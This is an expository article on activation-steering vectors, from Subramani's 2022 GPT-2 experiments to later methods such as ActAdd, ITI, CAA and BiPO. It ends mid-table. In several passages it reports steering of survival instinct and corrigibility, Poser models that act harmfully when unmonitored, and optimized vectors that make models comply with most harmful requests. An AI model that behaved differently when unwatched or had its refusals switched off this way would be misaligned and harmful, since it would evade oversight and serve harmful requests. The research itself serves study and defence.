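# Nishant Subramani's steering vectors and the activation steering methods that followed

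## What Subramani's steering vectors are and what the 2022 experiments showed

Activation steering, or activation engineering, changes a language model's output by changing the numbers the model computes as it runs, without retraining it. Researchers usually do this by adding a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state. The term "steering vector" goes back to *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), in which Subramani, Suresh and Peters used one such vector to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write out a chosen sentence word for word.

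Nishant Subramani studies the internal workings of language models at Carnegie Mellon University, and began a doctorate there under Mona Diab in 2023. Subramani started the work on steering earlier, during master's research at New York University with Kyunghyun Cho and Samuel Bowman, and developed it into its 2022 form at the Allen Institute for AI under Matthew Peters.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and the version in these experiments has 12 layers that run in sequence. An embedding table first turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and the list of numbers for one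 token at one layer is an activation, or hidden state. Inside a layer, self-attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the output head turns the final activation into probabilities for the next token.

Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same for every text. This size of GPT-2 has 117 million weights. A frozen model is a trained model whose weights researchers leave unchanged, so any change in its output on the same input comes from what they added from outside.

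### The question of 2019

The research began with a general question about text generation. By 2019, many researchers used pretrained language models as general-purpose encoders, which turn text into numbers that other programs can use. In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) asked whether a frozen model could also serve as a general-purpose decoder, which turns such numbers back into text. For that, every sentence would need a vector that makes the model reproduce it. They studied only whether such vectors exist, not how an encoder might produce them.

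Their models were LSTMs, a design that transformers have since largely replaced. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward from step to step. The team trained three sizes on 50 million sentences of news text, froze them, and searched for a vector that would make a given sentence as probable as possible when added to the hidden state at every step. The largest model reproduced 99 per cent of the tokens in 100 sentences from outside its training data, using a vector of 4,096 numbers, as many as its whole state contains. The smallest model reproduced at most 73 per cent, and long sentences were harder for all three.

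The search also depended on the optimization method. With Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, scores were no higher than 1 out of 100, so the team had to use a slower method called nonlinear conjugate gradient.

This difficulty disappeared on GPT-2. In *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani and Suresh (2020) found that plain Adam was enough to recover sentences of up to 100 words with an average score above 98 out of 100. The vectors were also about a fifth as long, at 768 numbers. They still added the vector at the embedding, every layer and the output head. The 2022 paper added it at a single layer and, in the most minimal version, at a single token position. It also examined whether the vectors had uses besides reproducing text.

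### How the 2022 method finds a vector

Subramani and colleagues start from a hypothesis: the information needed to steer a model towards a sentence is already inside the model. If so, nobody has to train it in, and the task is to find it. Most rival methods of the time fine-tuned the model, learned a special prompt or trained an extra network to guide the output. Here the only thing that changes is the vector, z. For a target sentence with tokens x₁ to x_T, the method looks for

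ẑ = arg max over z of Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z), with t running from 1 to T.

The objective is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens, each computed from the vector and the correct tokens before it. If the model gives the three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.01, and the sum of the natural logarithms is about −4.6. A perfect vector would bring every probability to 1 and the sum to 0.

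1. Draw z at random. In the main experiments it has 768 numbers, the same as an activation.
2. Choose the injection layer, and choose whether to add z at the first timestep (token position) only or at all of them.
3. Run the frozen model over the target sentence with z added in, and compute the sum above. The loss is the negative of this sum.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each number in z, how the loss would respond to a small change. Adam moves z in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeat this up to 500 times.
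5. Test the result. Give the model only z and a token that marks the beginning of a sentence, and take the most probable token at each step until the model produces an end marker or reaches 1,024 tokens. This is greedy decoding.

(The pseudocode in the paper has a plus sign where the gradient should be subtracted. The text describes gradient descent, and a literal plus would make the sentence less probable.)

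The last step is harder than the search because the model continues from its own output, so one wrong token can lead to more errors. But greedy decoding only needs the right token to be the most probable at each step, even if its probability is not close to 1. When z is injected at the first position only, it affects later tokens through self-attention, since every later position attends to the first one in the layers above the injection.

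*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026), a retrospective on this work, counts z as a steering vector for a sentence only if the model generates exactly that sentence under greedy decoding. Common usage has since widened to cover any vector that pushes the output towards a concept or trait.

### Recovering sentences from GPT-2

The main test used 256 sentences, 64 each from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia, ranging from 5 to 128 words. The team scored the output with BLEU-4, which measures how many of the one- to four-word sequences in the output also occur in the target. Identical texts score 100.

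| Where the vector goes in | All timesteps | First timestep only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 33.99 | not reported |
| Layer 6, after self-attention | 100.0 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward network | 100.0 | 99.25 |
| Every layer | 100.0 | 91.72 |
| Output head | 6.72 | not reported |

Injecting a steering vector at any single layer from 1 to 9, not just layer 6, scored above 98 (the paper numbers the layers from 0 to 11). Injection scored badly only at the two ends of the network.

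Injection at the output head fails because a vector added there shifts each candidate token's score by the same amount at every position, so it can favour certain words but cannot put them in order. The reason for the failure at the embedding is less clear. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the embedding captures only low-level information. They used a smaller learning rate there than in the single-layer runs (0.01 against 1), so the comparison is not quite even, but injection after the first self-attention block did just as badly at the higher rate, scoring 33.25.

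Later work suggests that the trouble is partly the size of the model. Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, trained the embedding of one extra input token to make a frozen model reproduce a text. GPT-2 recovered 11 of 20 passages of 100 characters and none of 1,000 characters. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with roughly 60 times as many weights, recovered all of them. Subramani's team had tried something similar on GPT-2 in 2022, placing trained vectors in front of the sentence as a kind of prompt. One such vector scored 81.7, and even 50 of them did not match a single vector in the middle of the network.

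The search was also reliable. The team ran it from eight random starting points for each of the 64 book sentences. For 63 of them, all eight runs found a vector that recovered the sentence perfectly. In a plot of the vectors for 20 of these sentences, each sentence's eight vectors formed a tight cluster, separate from the others. The average of a sentence's eight vectors also worked, with a mean score of 99.4.

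This geometry may not hold in other settings. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) also searched for several vectors per text, but at the input of a model with 1.3 billion weights. The vectors they found for one text were often as far apart as vectors for different texts, and points on the line between two vectors for the same text produced errors. The model, the texts and the place of injection all differ from those in the 2022 experiments, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

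### How much the vectors memorize

A vector of 768 numbers takes 1,536 bytes at half precision, while a text of 128 words takes about 896 bytes by the 2022 paper's estimate. The vector therefore has room for the whole text, so perfect recovery could in principle mean that the search stored the text in the vector and the model did little more than decode it.

Subramani's team also tested shorter vectors, using a fixed random matrix to expand them to full size. The score fell to 93.93 with 576 numbers, 83.29 with 384 and 43.43 with 192. Short sentences could still be reproduced at every size, and long ones got worse the most.

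To test for memorization, Subramani and colleagues compared the 64 book sentences with two control sets. One contained the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, and the other contained sequences of matching length made of tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary. Recovery was best for the real sentences, worse for the shuffled ones and worst for the random sequences. If the vector only stored the tokens, without relying on the model's knowledge of language, recovery should have been the same for all three sets. The differences rule out pure storage, and the gap between real and shuffled text shows that word order matters.

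The vectors may still store a good deal of the text themselves. The earlier papers had already found that gibberish can be recovered too. Subramani says in the retrospective that a vector in the LSTM experiments could hold random sequences of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly. In the 2020 experiments on GPT-2, the error was about five times higher for gibberish than for real text, but Subramani and Suresh still called the scores high and concluded that the vectors memorize and also draw on the language model.

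Kuratov and colleagues later measured this mixture. One trained input vector made frozen Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of book text, and up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. In both cases the vector removed about the same amount of uncertainty, roughly 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words. This suggests that a vector supplies a more or less fixed amount of information, which is enough for more tokens of real text because the model can already predict much of it. For Pythia-160M, a model close to GPT-2 in size, the limits were 80 tokens of book text and 65 of random words.

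The 2022 ranking of real, shuffled and gibberish text is what we would expect if the vector stores a limited amount of information and the model's own predictions supply the rest. The controls show that the model helps, but they don't establish whether the vector holds anything like the meaning of the sentence.

The 2022 paper also tested more directly whether the vectors are arbitrary codes. The team took pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity and measured how closely the two steering vectors in each pair pointed the same way. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 52 out of a possible 100, compared with 26 for averages of GPT-2's final activations. Similar sentences therefore tend to get similar vectors, so the vectors are not arbitrary. But similar sentences also share words, and methods that combine ready-made word vectors with suitable weights scored higher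 on this benchmark.

Points between two steering vectors often produced grammatical mixtures of the two original sentences. But when the team randomly sampled 24 vectors from a distribution with the same mean and spread as 4,000 real ones, 5 produced full sentences and 19 produced single tokens or short phrases.

### Changing the sentiment of a sentence

The experiment closest to later uses of steering vectors took restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and tried to turn negative sentences positive and positive ones negative. Subramani and colleagues took 100 positive and 100 negative sentences and ran the search on each, which gave 200 optimized vectors. They averaged the vectors in each class and subtracted one average from the other:

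z_topositive = (mean of the positive vectors) − (mean of the negative vectors).

To change a new negative sentence, they first found the steering vector for that sentence by the same search. Then they added the offset, multiplied by a steering strength λ, and let GPT-2 decode from the sum:

ẑ = z_sentence + λ · z_topositive.

For the opposite change they reversed the subtraction. The vector went in at layer 7, after self-attention, at the first timestep.

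One of their examples is "the desserts were very bland." At strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 the output is the same sentence, and at 1.5 and 2.0 it is "the desserts were very tasty". Steering from positive to negative was less smooth. "The taste is excellent!" is also unchanged up to 1.0, but at 1.5 GPT-2 produces "bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and at 2.0 it produces "the taste is unpleasant." They often found such repetition of words and phrases at high strengths, and they judged the change from negative to positive more fluent and accurate overall. Sometimes the output also lost the original subject, as when a sentence about finding good local spots while travelling became "it was always going to be a long time."

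Across the whole test set, Subramani and colleagues used a separate classifier to check whether the sentiment had flipped, and BLEU to check how much of the original wording remained. The steering vectors performed comparably to an autoencoder that other researchers had built and trained for this task, and stayed competitive with as few as 10 labelled sentences per class. Systems that borrowed techniques from machine translation did much better, though on a different test set and with far more training data.

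The team also tested 19 other style changes, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. On most of those with published baselines, the method beat a fine-tuned GPT-2. These scores are harder to interpret because they measure word overlap with a reference answer, and the steering strength was only 0.25. In the Yelp examples, even a strength of 0.5 often had no effect, so some of the high scores may come from sentences that barely changed.

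Still, the sentiment experiment gives the 2022 hypothesis its best support. When the team added an average taken from other people's reviews, GPT-2 produced "the desserts were very tasty," a fluent sentence with one adjective replaced by its opposite, although nobody had searched for a vector that produces that sentence. This result would be hard to explain if the vectors merely stored tokens. Subramani and his colleagues argue that GPT-2 had already learned what separates a good review from a bad one, and that 200 labelled sentences and some subtraction were enough to use that knowledge without changing any weights. They showed this for short sentences in one model with 117 million weights. Subramani says they chose that model because the project began before GPT-3 came out in 2020, at a time when researchers still commonly studied models of this size.

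The sentiment offset is the average of one class's vectors minus the average of the other's, which Subramani now calls a difference of means. Each of these vectors was optimized in its own search, unlike the activations GPT-2 computes when it reads the reviews. Computing those activations takes a single pass through the model per sentence, and most of the methods that followed from 2023 derived their vectors from them. The 2022 procedure also needed another search for every sentence it was to change, so it could edit existing sentences but not yet steer whatever a model writes next.

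## Four later methods and the credit they give Subramani

The best-known methods of 2023 removed this limit. They differ mainly in which contrasting examples they use to compute a vector and where they apply it.

### Subtracting one prompt from another

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced Activation Addition, or ActAdd, which needs only two short prompts. One expresses the property that the output should have, and the other expresses its opposite. The frozen model reads both, and the method subtracts their activations at a chosen layer:

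v = h(positive prompt) − h(negative prompt).

The model then reads the user's prompt up to the same layer. There the method adds the difference, multiplied by a steering strength c, and the model carries on as usual:

h_steered = h(user's prompt) + c · v.

Strictly speaking, v is a short series of vectors, one for each token position in the two prompts. If one prompt is shorter, the method pads it with spaces. The vector at the first position is zero because every prompt starts with the same special token and GPT-2 computes each activation only from the tokens up to that point. The 2022 experiments instead added a single vector at the first position or at every position.

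The standard example adds the vector "Love" minus "Hate", with a strength of 5, at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you're a wonderful person". The team picked this completion from three attempts. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" worked badly even at a strength of 10, and the team spent an hour trying to find a vector that made the model write in French without success.

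A more systematic test used weddings as the topic. The measure was the share of completions that contained wedding-related words.

That share was over 90 per cent with the vector at layer 6, the best layer, and about 2 per cent without steering. Counting words doesn't measure the quality of the text, but Turner and colleagues also found that a wedding vector made GPT-2-XL better at predicting real sentences about weddings and left it about as good at predicting other sentences. Steering worked less well on other topics. It made completions more relevant by 5 to 20 per cent, as judged by GPT-3.5, except on the topic "art".

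When Turner's team first presented the method in May 2023, they called the 2022 paper the most closely related work. They said others had already steered language models by adding vectors to the residual stream, and claimed only to be the first to do so without optimization. In their later paper, they cite Subramani's team for the term "steering vector" and object that the 2022 method needs gradient descent for each new vector. They also cite the team for finding that the middle layers work best, although their own wedding vector did best at layer 6 of 48.

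### Shifting selected attention heads towards the truth

A model can contain information that its answers do not reflect. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) measured this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from activations. On Meta's LLaMA-7B, they found a gap of about 40 per cent between a probe's accuracy at telling true answers from false ones and the model's own accuracy when answering. They designed Inference-Time Intervention, or ITI, to close this gap.

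Self-attention in each layer consists of several parallel parts, called heads, and each head adds its own contribution to the residual stream. Li and colleagues trained one probe per head on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. With the true and false answers supplied for each question, this gave 5,918 labelled pairs. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3 per cent. ITI leaves most heads alone and shifts the output x of the most accurate ones:

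x_steered = x + α · σ · θ.

Here θ is the truthful direction for that head. In the main experiments, it points from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones. The standard deviation of the head's activations along this direction is σ, so the strength α sets how many standard deviations the output moves. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and an α of 15 when tuning on LLaMA-7B. The same shift applies at every new token, so developers can also store it in the model's bias terms, which are constants that a layer already adds.

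In the main result, the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Li and colleagues call this score truthfulness in their abstract. It is the product of one score for true answers and one for informative answers, so a model cannot do well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. The score for true answers alone rose from 32.7 to 66.6 per cent. The team always tested the directions on questions that they had not used to find them.

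The gain was smaller on LLaMA-7B without instruction training. When Li and colleagues used only 5 per cent of the questions to find the directions, the combined score rose from 30.5 to 43.5. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt scored 49.5 without the intervention and 51.4 with it. The directions carried over somewhat to other tests, such as Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent.

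Li and colleagues cite Subramani's 2022 paper and Turner's early work as evidence that steering vectors, "both trained and hand-selected", can change the style of a text. But they trace the idea of perturbing activations to the "plug-and-play" methods that began in 2019. Turner and colleagues describe ITI, Li's method, as an independent development.

### Averaging over many questions

The two prompts in a single pair differ in many accidental ways besides the intended one, and all of these differences end up in the vector. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Turner is a co-author, and many later papers cite the work under Panickssery's former name, Rimsky.

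Contrastive Activation Addition, or CAA, uses multiple-choice questions with two answers, A and B. One of them asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, and they differ only in the answer letter at the end. If D is the set of questions, p a question, and c₊ and c₋ the letters for and against the behaviour, the vector is

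v = (1/|D|) · Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)],

where a is the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer. This is a difference of means, and computing it takes less than five minutes on one graphics processor. CAA then adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, which had already had safety training. The table gives their results for the 13-billion-parameter version, with the vector applied at layer 13. Each score is the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, across 50 questions that the team had not used to make the vector.

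| Behaviour | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Steering could strongly increase or decrease corrigibility, the model's willingness to let people correct or change it. A system prompt asking for corrigible behaviour raised the score to 0.79 without steering, and adding the vector raised it to 0.93.

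Multiple-choice scores for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, barely moved, and adding the vector slightly lowered them. Sycophancy vectors had a clearer effect on free text. When a user suggested eating only dessert at every meal, the smaller Llama 2 model called this "a great idea" with the vector added, and warned about sugar and fat with it subtracted. GPT-4's ratings of open-ended answers moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviours. Multiple-choice scores therefore don't reliably predict how a vector will change what the model writes.

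Panickssery and colleagues cite the 2022 paper first in a list of six examples of activation engineering, but leave it out of their discussion of related work, which starts with ActAdd. They credit Li's team with using the same mean difference, but do not mention that the 2022 sentiment offset was also a difference of means.

### Reading a concept and then adding it

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) made steering part of a wider programme that aimed to find high-level concepts such as honesty in a model's activations, use them to monitor the model, and change them. They called this combination of reading and control representation engineering.

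To read a concept, the team puts each example into a template question about it, such as how much happiness a scenario contains, and records the activation at the last token. For a behaviour such as honesty, they instruct the model to be honest in one prompt and dishonest in another, and record activations throughout the response. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. The team then takes the difference between the activations in each pair and applies principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, called the reading vector.

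For behaviours, Zou and colleagues reverse the sign of every other difference before applying PCA. PCA normally measures variation around the average, so if all the differences pointed the same way, it would miss the shared direction the team is looking for. Alternating the signs makes that direction the main source of variation. PCA does not determine which end of the direction means "honest", so the team has to determine that from a few labelled examples.

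The dot product of the reading vector v with a new activation h then measures how strongly the concept is present. For control, the simplest operation is the one used in the other methods, h_steered = h ± v, with v scaled as needed. Another removes the concept by subtracting the part of h that lies along v:

h_steered = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v.

A fixed reading vector pushes every input in the same direction, so Zou and colleagues also tried a "contrast vector" that is recomputed for each input. They ran the input with two opposed instructions, "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. In another variant, they trained small additional weight matrices to produce the shift, so the model was no longer frozen.

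They compared these methods on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion weights chose the true answer 35.9 per cent of the time without intervention. A variant of ActAdd raised this to 38.8 per cent, the reading vector to 42.4, the trained matrices to 47.5 and the contrast vector to 54.0. The largest improvements therefore came from methods other than adding one fixed vector, though the contrast vector needed more than three times as much computation for each answer. These figures cannot be compared with Alpaca's 65.1 per cent under ITI, because Alpaca is a different model and was scored on written answers.

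Zou and colleagues cite no paper by Subramani. They describe ActAdd as the result of a series of blog posts by Turner's team, and also cite ITI, arithmetic on word vectors and earlier work on editing images. Any influence of the 2022 paper on their work is therefore indirect, through ActAdd.

### Who was first

Subramani writes that the 2019 and 2022 papers proposed steering vectors "for the first time", and that the 2022 paper was the first to show that a model can be steered towards a concept at inference time without retraining. Whether this is right depends on whether the term, the operation or the use is supposed to be new.

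Subramani's claim that the term "steering vector" was coined in the 2022 paper is the easiest to accept. Turner's team cites that paper for the term. The abstract of the 2019 paper still uses the phrase "continuous representation".

The closest rival to Subramani's early work on adding vectors to a frozen model's activations is the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), by Dathathri and colleagues. Turner and colleagues call it an early antecedent of activation engineering. PPLM uses a separate classifier for each attribute, such as positive sentiment. As the model writes, PPLM uses the classifier's gradient to adjust the model's stored activations so that the text fits the attribute better. Subramani, Bowman and Cho posted their LSTM experiments in July 2019, and PPLM followed in December. Their method added one fixed vector, while PPLM keeps computing new adjustments.

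The vector arithmetic behind these methods goes back at least to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues showed that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve some analogies. By 2016 researchers were using the same arithmetic with image generators. White, for example, computed a "smile vector" by subtracting the average vector for non-smiling faces from the average for smiling ones. White also found a problem that applies to any contrastive vector. Women smiled more often in the photographs, so the vector made faces look less masculine unless the examples were balanced by gender.

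The claim about use is the weakest. PPLM had steered the sentiment of a frozen model's text more than two years before the 2022 paper, and Subramani's retrospective does not cite it. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the 2022 team could reuse one sentiment offset on new sentences without a classifier to guide each step. But the retrospective gives the formula for the offset without mentioning the search that each new sentence still needed, which makes the experiment look more like the later methods than it was. Truthfulness and corrigibility, the kinds of behaviour that matter most for safety, became targets only in 2023.

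A paper can come first without starting a line of research, and the evidence that the 2022 paper started this one is mixed. The field uses its term, and Turner's team considered its results highly similar to their own. But the same team had already worked out the subtraction on a small network that solves mazes. They subtracted the network's activations on a maze without cheese from its activations on the same maze with cheese. When they removed the resulting vector from the network's activations, the network behaved as if the cheese were not there. Li's team looked back to PPLM, and Zou's team did not use the 2022 paper at all.

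These citations make it more likely that the 2022 paper was one of several antecedents than that it founded the later methods. They can't prove where an idea came from, since researchers often find related work after they have had the idea. Subramani partly concedes this point about influence, noting that concept steering took off in "the activation space" rather than in the space of optimized vectors that the 2022 paper explored.

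## Whether to optimize a vector or compute it from contrasts

Contrastive vectors have the practical advantage of needing no gradient search. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, call the 2022 search for a separate vector per sentence "highly impractical" for larger models. Anyone can also read the examples that define a contrastive vector. Averaging over many pairs, as CAA does, reduces noise. Over 100 pairs, random differences shrink to about a tenth of their size in a single pair, while a difference that all the pairs share stays the same size.

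Optimizing a vector targets the model's output directly, as in Subramani's 2022 work, and needs no dataset of contrasting examples. In *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a 2025 post about research with Cohan, Dunefsky argues that this matters most for rare misbehaviour. If a model behaves well on almost all inputs and nobody knows which ones set off the bad behaviour, researchers cannot collect examples of it to contrast with the good behaviour. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) notes that trained vectors can give strong control, but lists harder training, more settings to tune and less interpretable results as drawbacks.

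### A two-dimensional example

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two approaches can disagree. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and only the first one drives the behaviour. The second reflects something irrelevant, such as the topic of the examples. Activations on positive examples average (2, 3) and those on negative examples average (1, 0), so the contrastive vector is

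v = (2, 3) − (1, 0) = (1, 3).

The contrastive vector (1, 3) has length √10, or about 3.16. A step of length 1 in its direction raises the behaviour by 1/3.16, or about 0.32, and the irrelevant number by 0.95. If we optimize for the behaviour itself, we get the direction (1, 0), which raises the behaviour by 1 per step. A higher steering strength would give the contrastive vector the same effect on the behaviour, but it would also raise the irrelevant number by 3, and more examples of the same kind would not fix this.

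Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this failure in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They computed steering vectors for ten concepts, first from a balanced set of examples and then from a set of the same size in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one topic. Each vector was the concept's average activation minus the mean of the averages for all concepts. With the skewed examples, the vectors pointed mostly towards the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction), and their steering score fell by 46 per cent.

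The same experiment also shows that the loss from skewed examples can be reduced without optimization. Xenos and colleagues used the examples of the other concepts to find directions of variation in the activations that many concepts share, and removed these directions from the vector. This takes one matrix calculation and no labels for the topic, and it reduced the loss to 12 per cent.

Under some conditions, the plain difference of means is already the right direction and takes the shortest route across the boundary between the positive and negative examples. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Genesis Steering* for activations that form an elliptical cloud, if the boundary is flat and at right angles to one of the cloud's main axes. For this to hold in the example above, the averages would have to differ only in the first number.

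Optimization can go wrong in the opposite way. Suppose the search maximizes the probability of one particular text. This probability rises by 1 with the first number and by 3 with the second, because the second number now makes the exact words of that text more likely. The optimized direction is then (1, 3), which raises the wider behaviour by only 0.32 per step. The search has made the text more likely, as intended, but the vector mostly produces those exact words.

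### Directions that classify and directions that steer

Li and colleagues compared several directions for making LLaMA-7B more truthful, including the difference of means and directions taken from the weights of their linear probes. They searched for the best strength for each direction separately. The combined score for true and informative answers was 30.5 per cent without steering, 31.2 with random directions, 34.8 with the probe directions and 42.3 with the difference of means.

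The contrastive vector clearly outperformed the probe's direction. But the probe was trained only to classify activations, without using the model's output, whereas the 2022 paper optimized its vectors on the output. A direction can separate true from false answers very well even if later layers make little use of it. The result is therefore evidence against steering with probes, but we can conclude little from it about vectors optimized on the output.

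### Optimizing on a single example

Dunefsky and Cohan optimized each vector on a single training example. They cite Subramani's 2022 paper for the basic objective. They also tried minimizing the probability of an unwanted text, and combining the two objectives. They then tested whether each vector changed the model's behaviour on other prompts.

Their main safety test used Poser, a collection of models that other researchers had finetuned to choose between harmless and harmful actions in fictional scenarios. Some choose the harmful action only if the scenario implies that nobody is monitoring them. In this test, researchers may use only prompts on which the model behaves well. Poser's creators had tried a contrastive vector under this rule. Both adding and subtracting it caused harmful choices, so it had not captured a direction from harmless to harmful.

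Dunefsky and Cohan optimized each vector on a single harmless prompt for one of these models. When they added their best vector, the model switched to the harmful action on 93.4 per cent of the prompts where it had behaved well. When they subtracted it, the model switched to the harmless action on 83.4 per cent of the prompts where it had behaved badly. These are strong results for a vector trained on one example, but it was the best of several, and the others' results varied. Optimizing a vector also requires a target answer. In Poser the model picks one of two options, so the harmful answer is easy to specify. Researchers who don't know what a model's misbehaviour would look like could not specify one.

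The results for refusals were similar. Dunefsky and Cohan trained 24 vectors, each on one example, to weaken the refusals of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The best made the model comply with 96.9 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test set, but only three of the 24 exceeded 70 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B they trained a single vector and adjusted it using a handful of other prompts, and it reached 93.1 per cent. Starting the model's answers with compliant words reached 30 per cent, so the vector did more than make a particular opening likely.

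In another experiment, Dunefsky and Cohan looked for vectors that would stop Gemma from retracting false statements placed at the start of its answers. If an answer starts by saying that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician, for instance, the model tends to continue with "Just kidding!" and then give the facts. The optimized vectors removed phrases like "Just kidding!", but the model still switched to the correct facts. A contrastive vector had the same effect, so this failure was not specific to optimization.

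### The AxBench comparison

Each of these experiments covers a few behaviours. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared a dozen methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, came from descriptions of features in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs are separate networks that learn, without labels, to break activations down into thousands of directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

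For each concept, the methods could use 144 examples. Half contained the concept, and GPT-4o mini wrote those. In the steering test, the model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. Wu and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to compute the score. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it fitted the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

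They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Full finetuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a learned vector | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
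| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector optimized on target texts | 0.026 | 0.912 |

Two lighter forms of finetuning scored 0.741 and 0.615. The linear probes detected concepts almost perfectly but barely steered the model, which repeats Li's result on a larger scale.

The vector in the last row is the most similar to the 2022 method, though it is optimized on 72 texts at once, and it scored lowest. ReFT-r1 also trains one direction by gradient descent on these texts, but the direction must also detect the concept during training, and the strength of the intervention depends on how strongly the concept is present. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the difference of means. In these results, optimization did much better or much worse than contrast, depending on the training method.

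Prompting beat every steering vector on average. According to Dunefsky, Turner's group at Google DeepMind also found that optimized vectors no longer beat prompting at making Gemini 1.5 more truthful. Dunefsky objects that safety researchers care most about models that would ignore such a prompt, but neither comparison tested a model like that.

### Training on pairs of answers

Opposed examples can also define the objective for optimizing a vector. Cao's team developed such a method because they doubted that contrastive vectors capture what a model would write. As in the CAA method, they gave Llama 2 Chat a question, here about whether to keep a buried treasure secret, and appended the letter of the wealth-seeking answer. The model then recommended honesty, even with the CAA vector for wealth-seeking added, so the activation at the letter came from an answer that the model did not go on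 to support.

Their method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), uses complete answers. For a question q, let y₊ be an answer that shows the behaviour and y₋ one that shows its opposite. The effect of a vector v on an answer y is the change in its log probability:

r(y, v) = log p(y | q, v) − log p(y | q).

BiPO then searches for the v that minimizes the average of

−log σ( d · β · [ r(y₊, d · v) − r(y₋, d · v) ] ),

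where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the steered model may move from the original. In each training step, d is randomly 1 or −1. If it is 1, the vector should favour y₊ over y₋. If it is −1, the method subtracts the vector, which should then favour y₋. One search gives a vector for a whole behaviour.

On Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion weights, Cao and colleagues' optimized vectors shifted four traits, including power-seeking and survival instinct, further in both directions than contrastive vectors did. Subtracting their vector for compliance with harmful requests reduced the success rate of a known attack from 16 per cent to 0, while subtracting the CAA vector left it at 16 per cent. The attack used text built for the unsteered model, so this result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who adapts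 to it.

BiPO's advantage did not carry over to AxBench. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that it scored below the difference of means there in three of four settings. They suspect that BiPO keeps the model too close to its original behaviour to produce answers that are very unlikely without steering, such as one about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Their own method, RePS, drops the comparison with the unsteered model and gives unlikely target answers more weight. It learns from 72 pairs per concept.

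*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct recent comparison. The table combines its results with the BiPO scores from Wu, Yu and colleagues, for one layer in each Gemma model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 |
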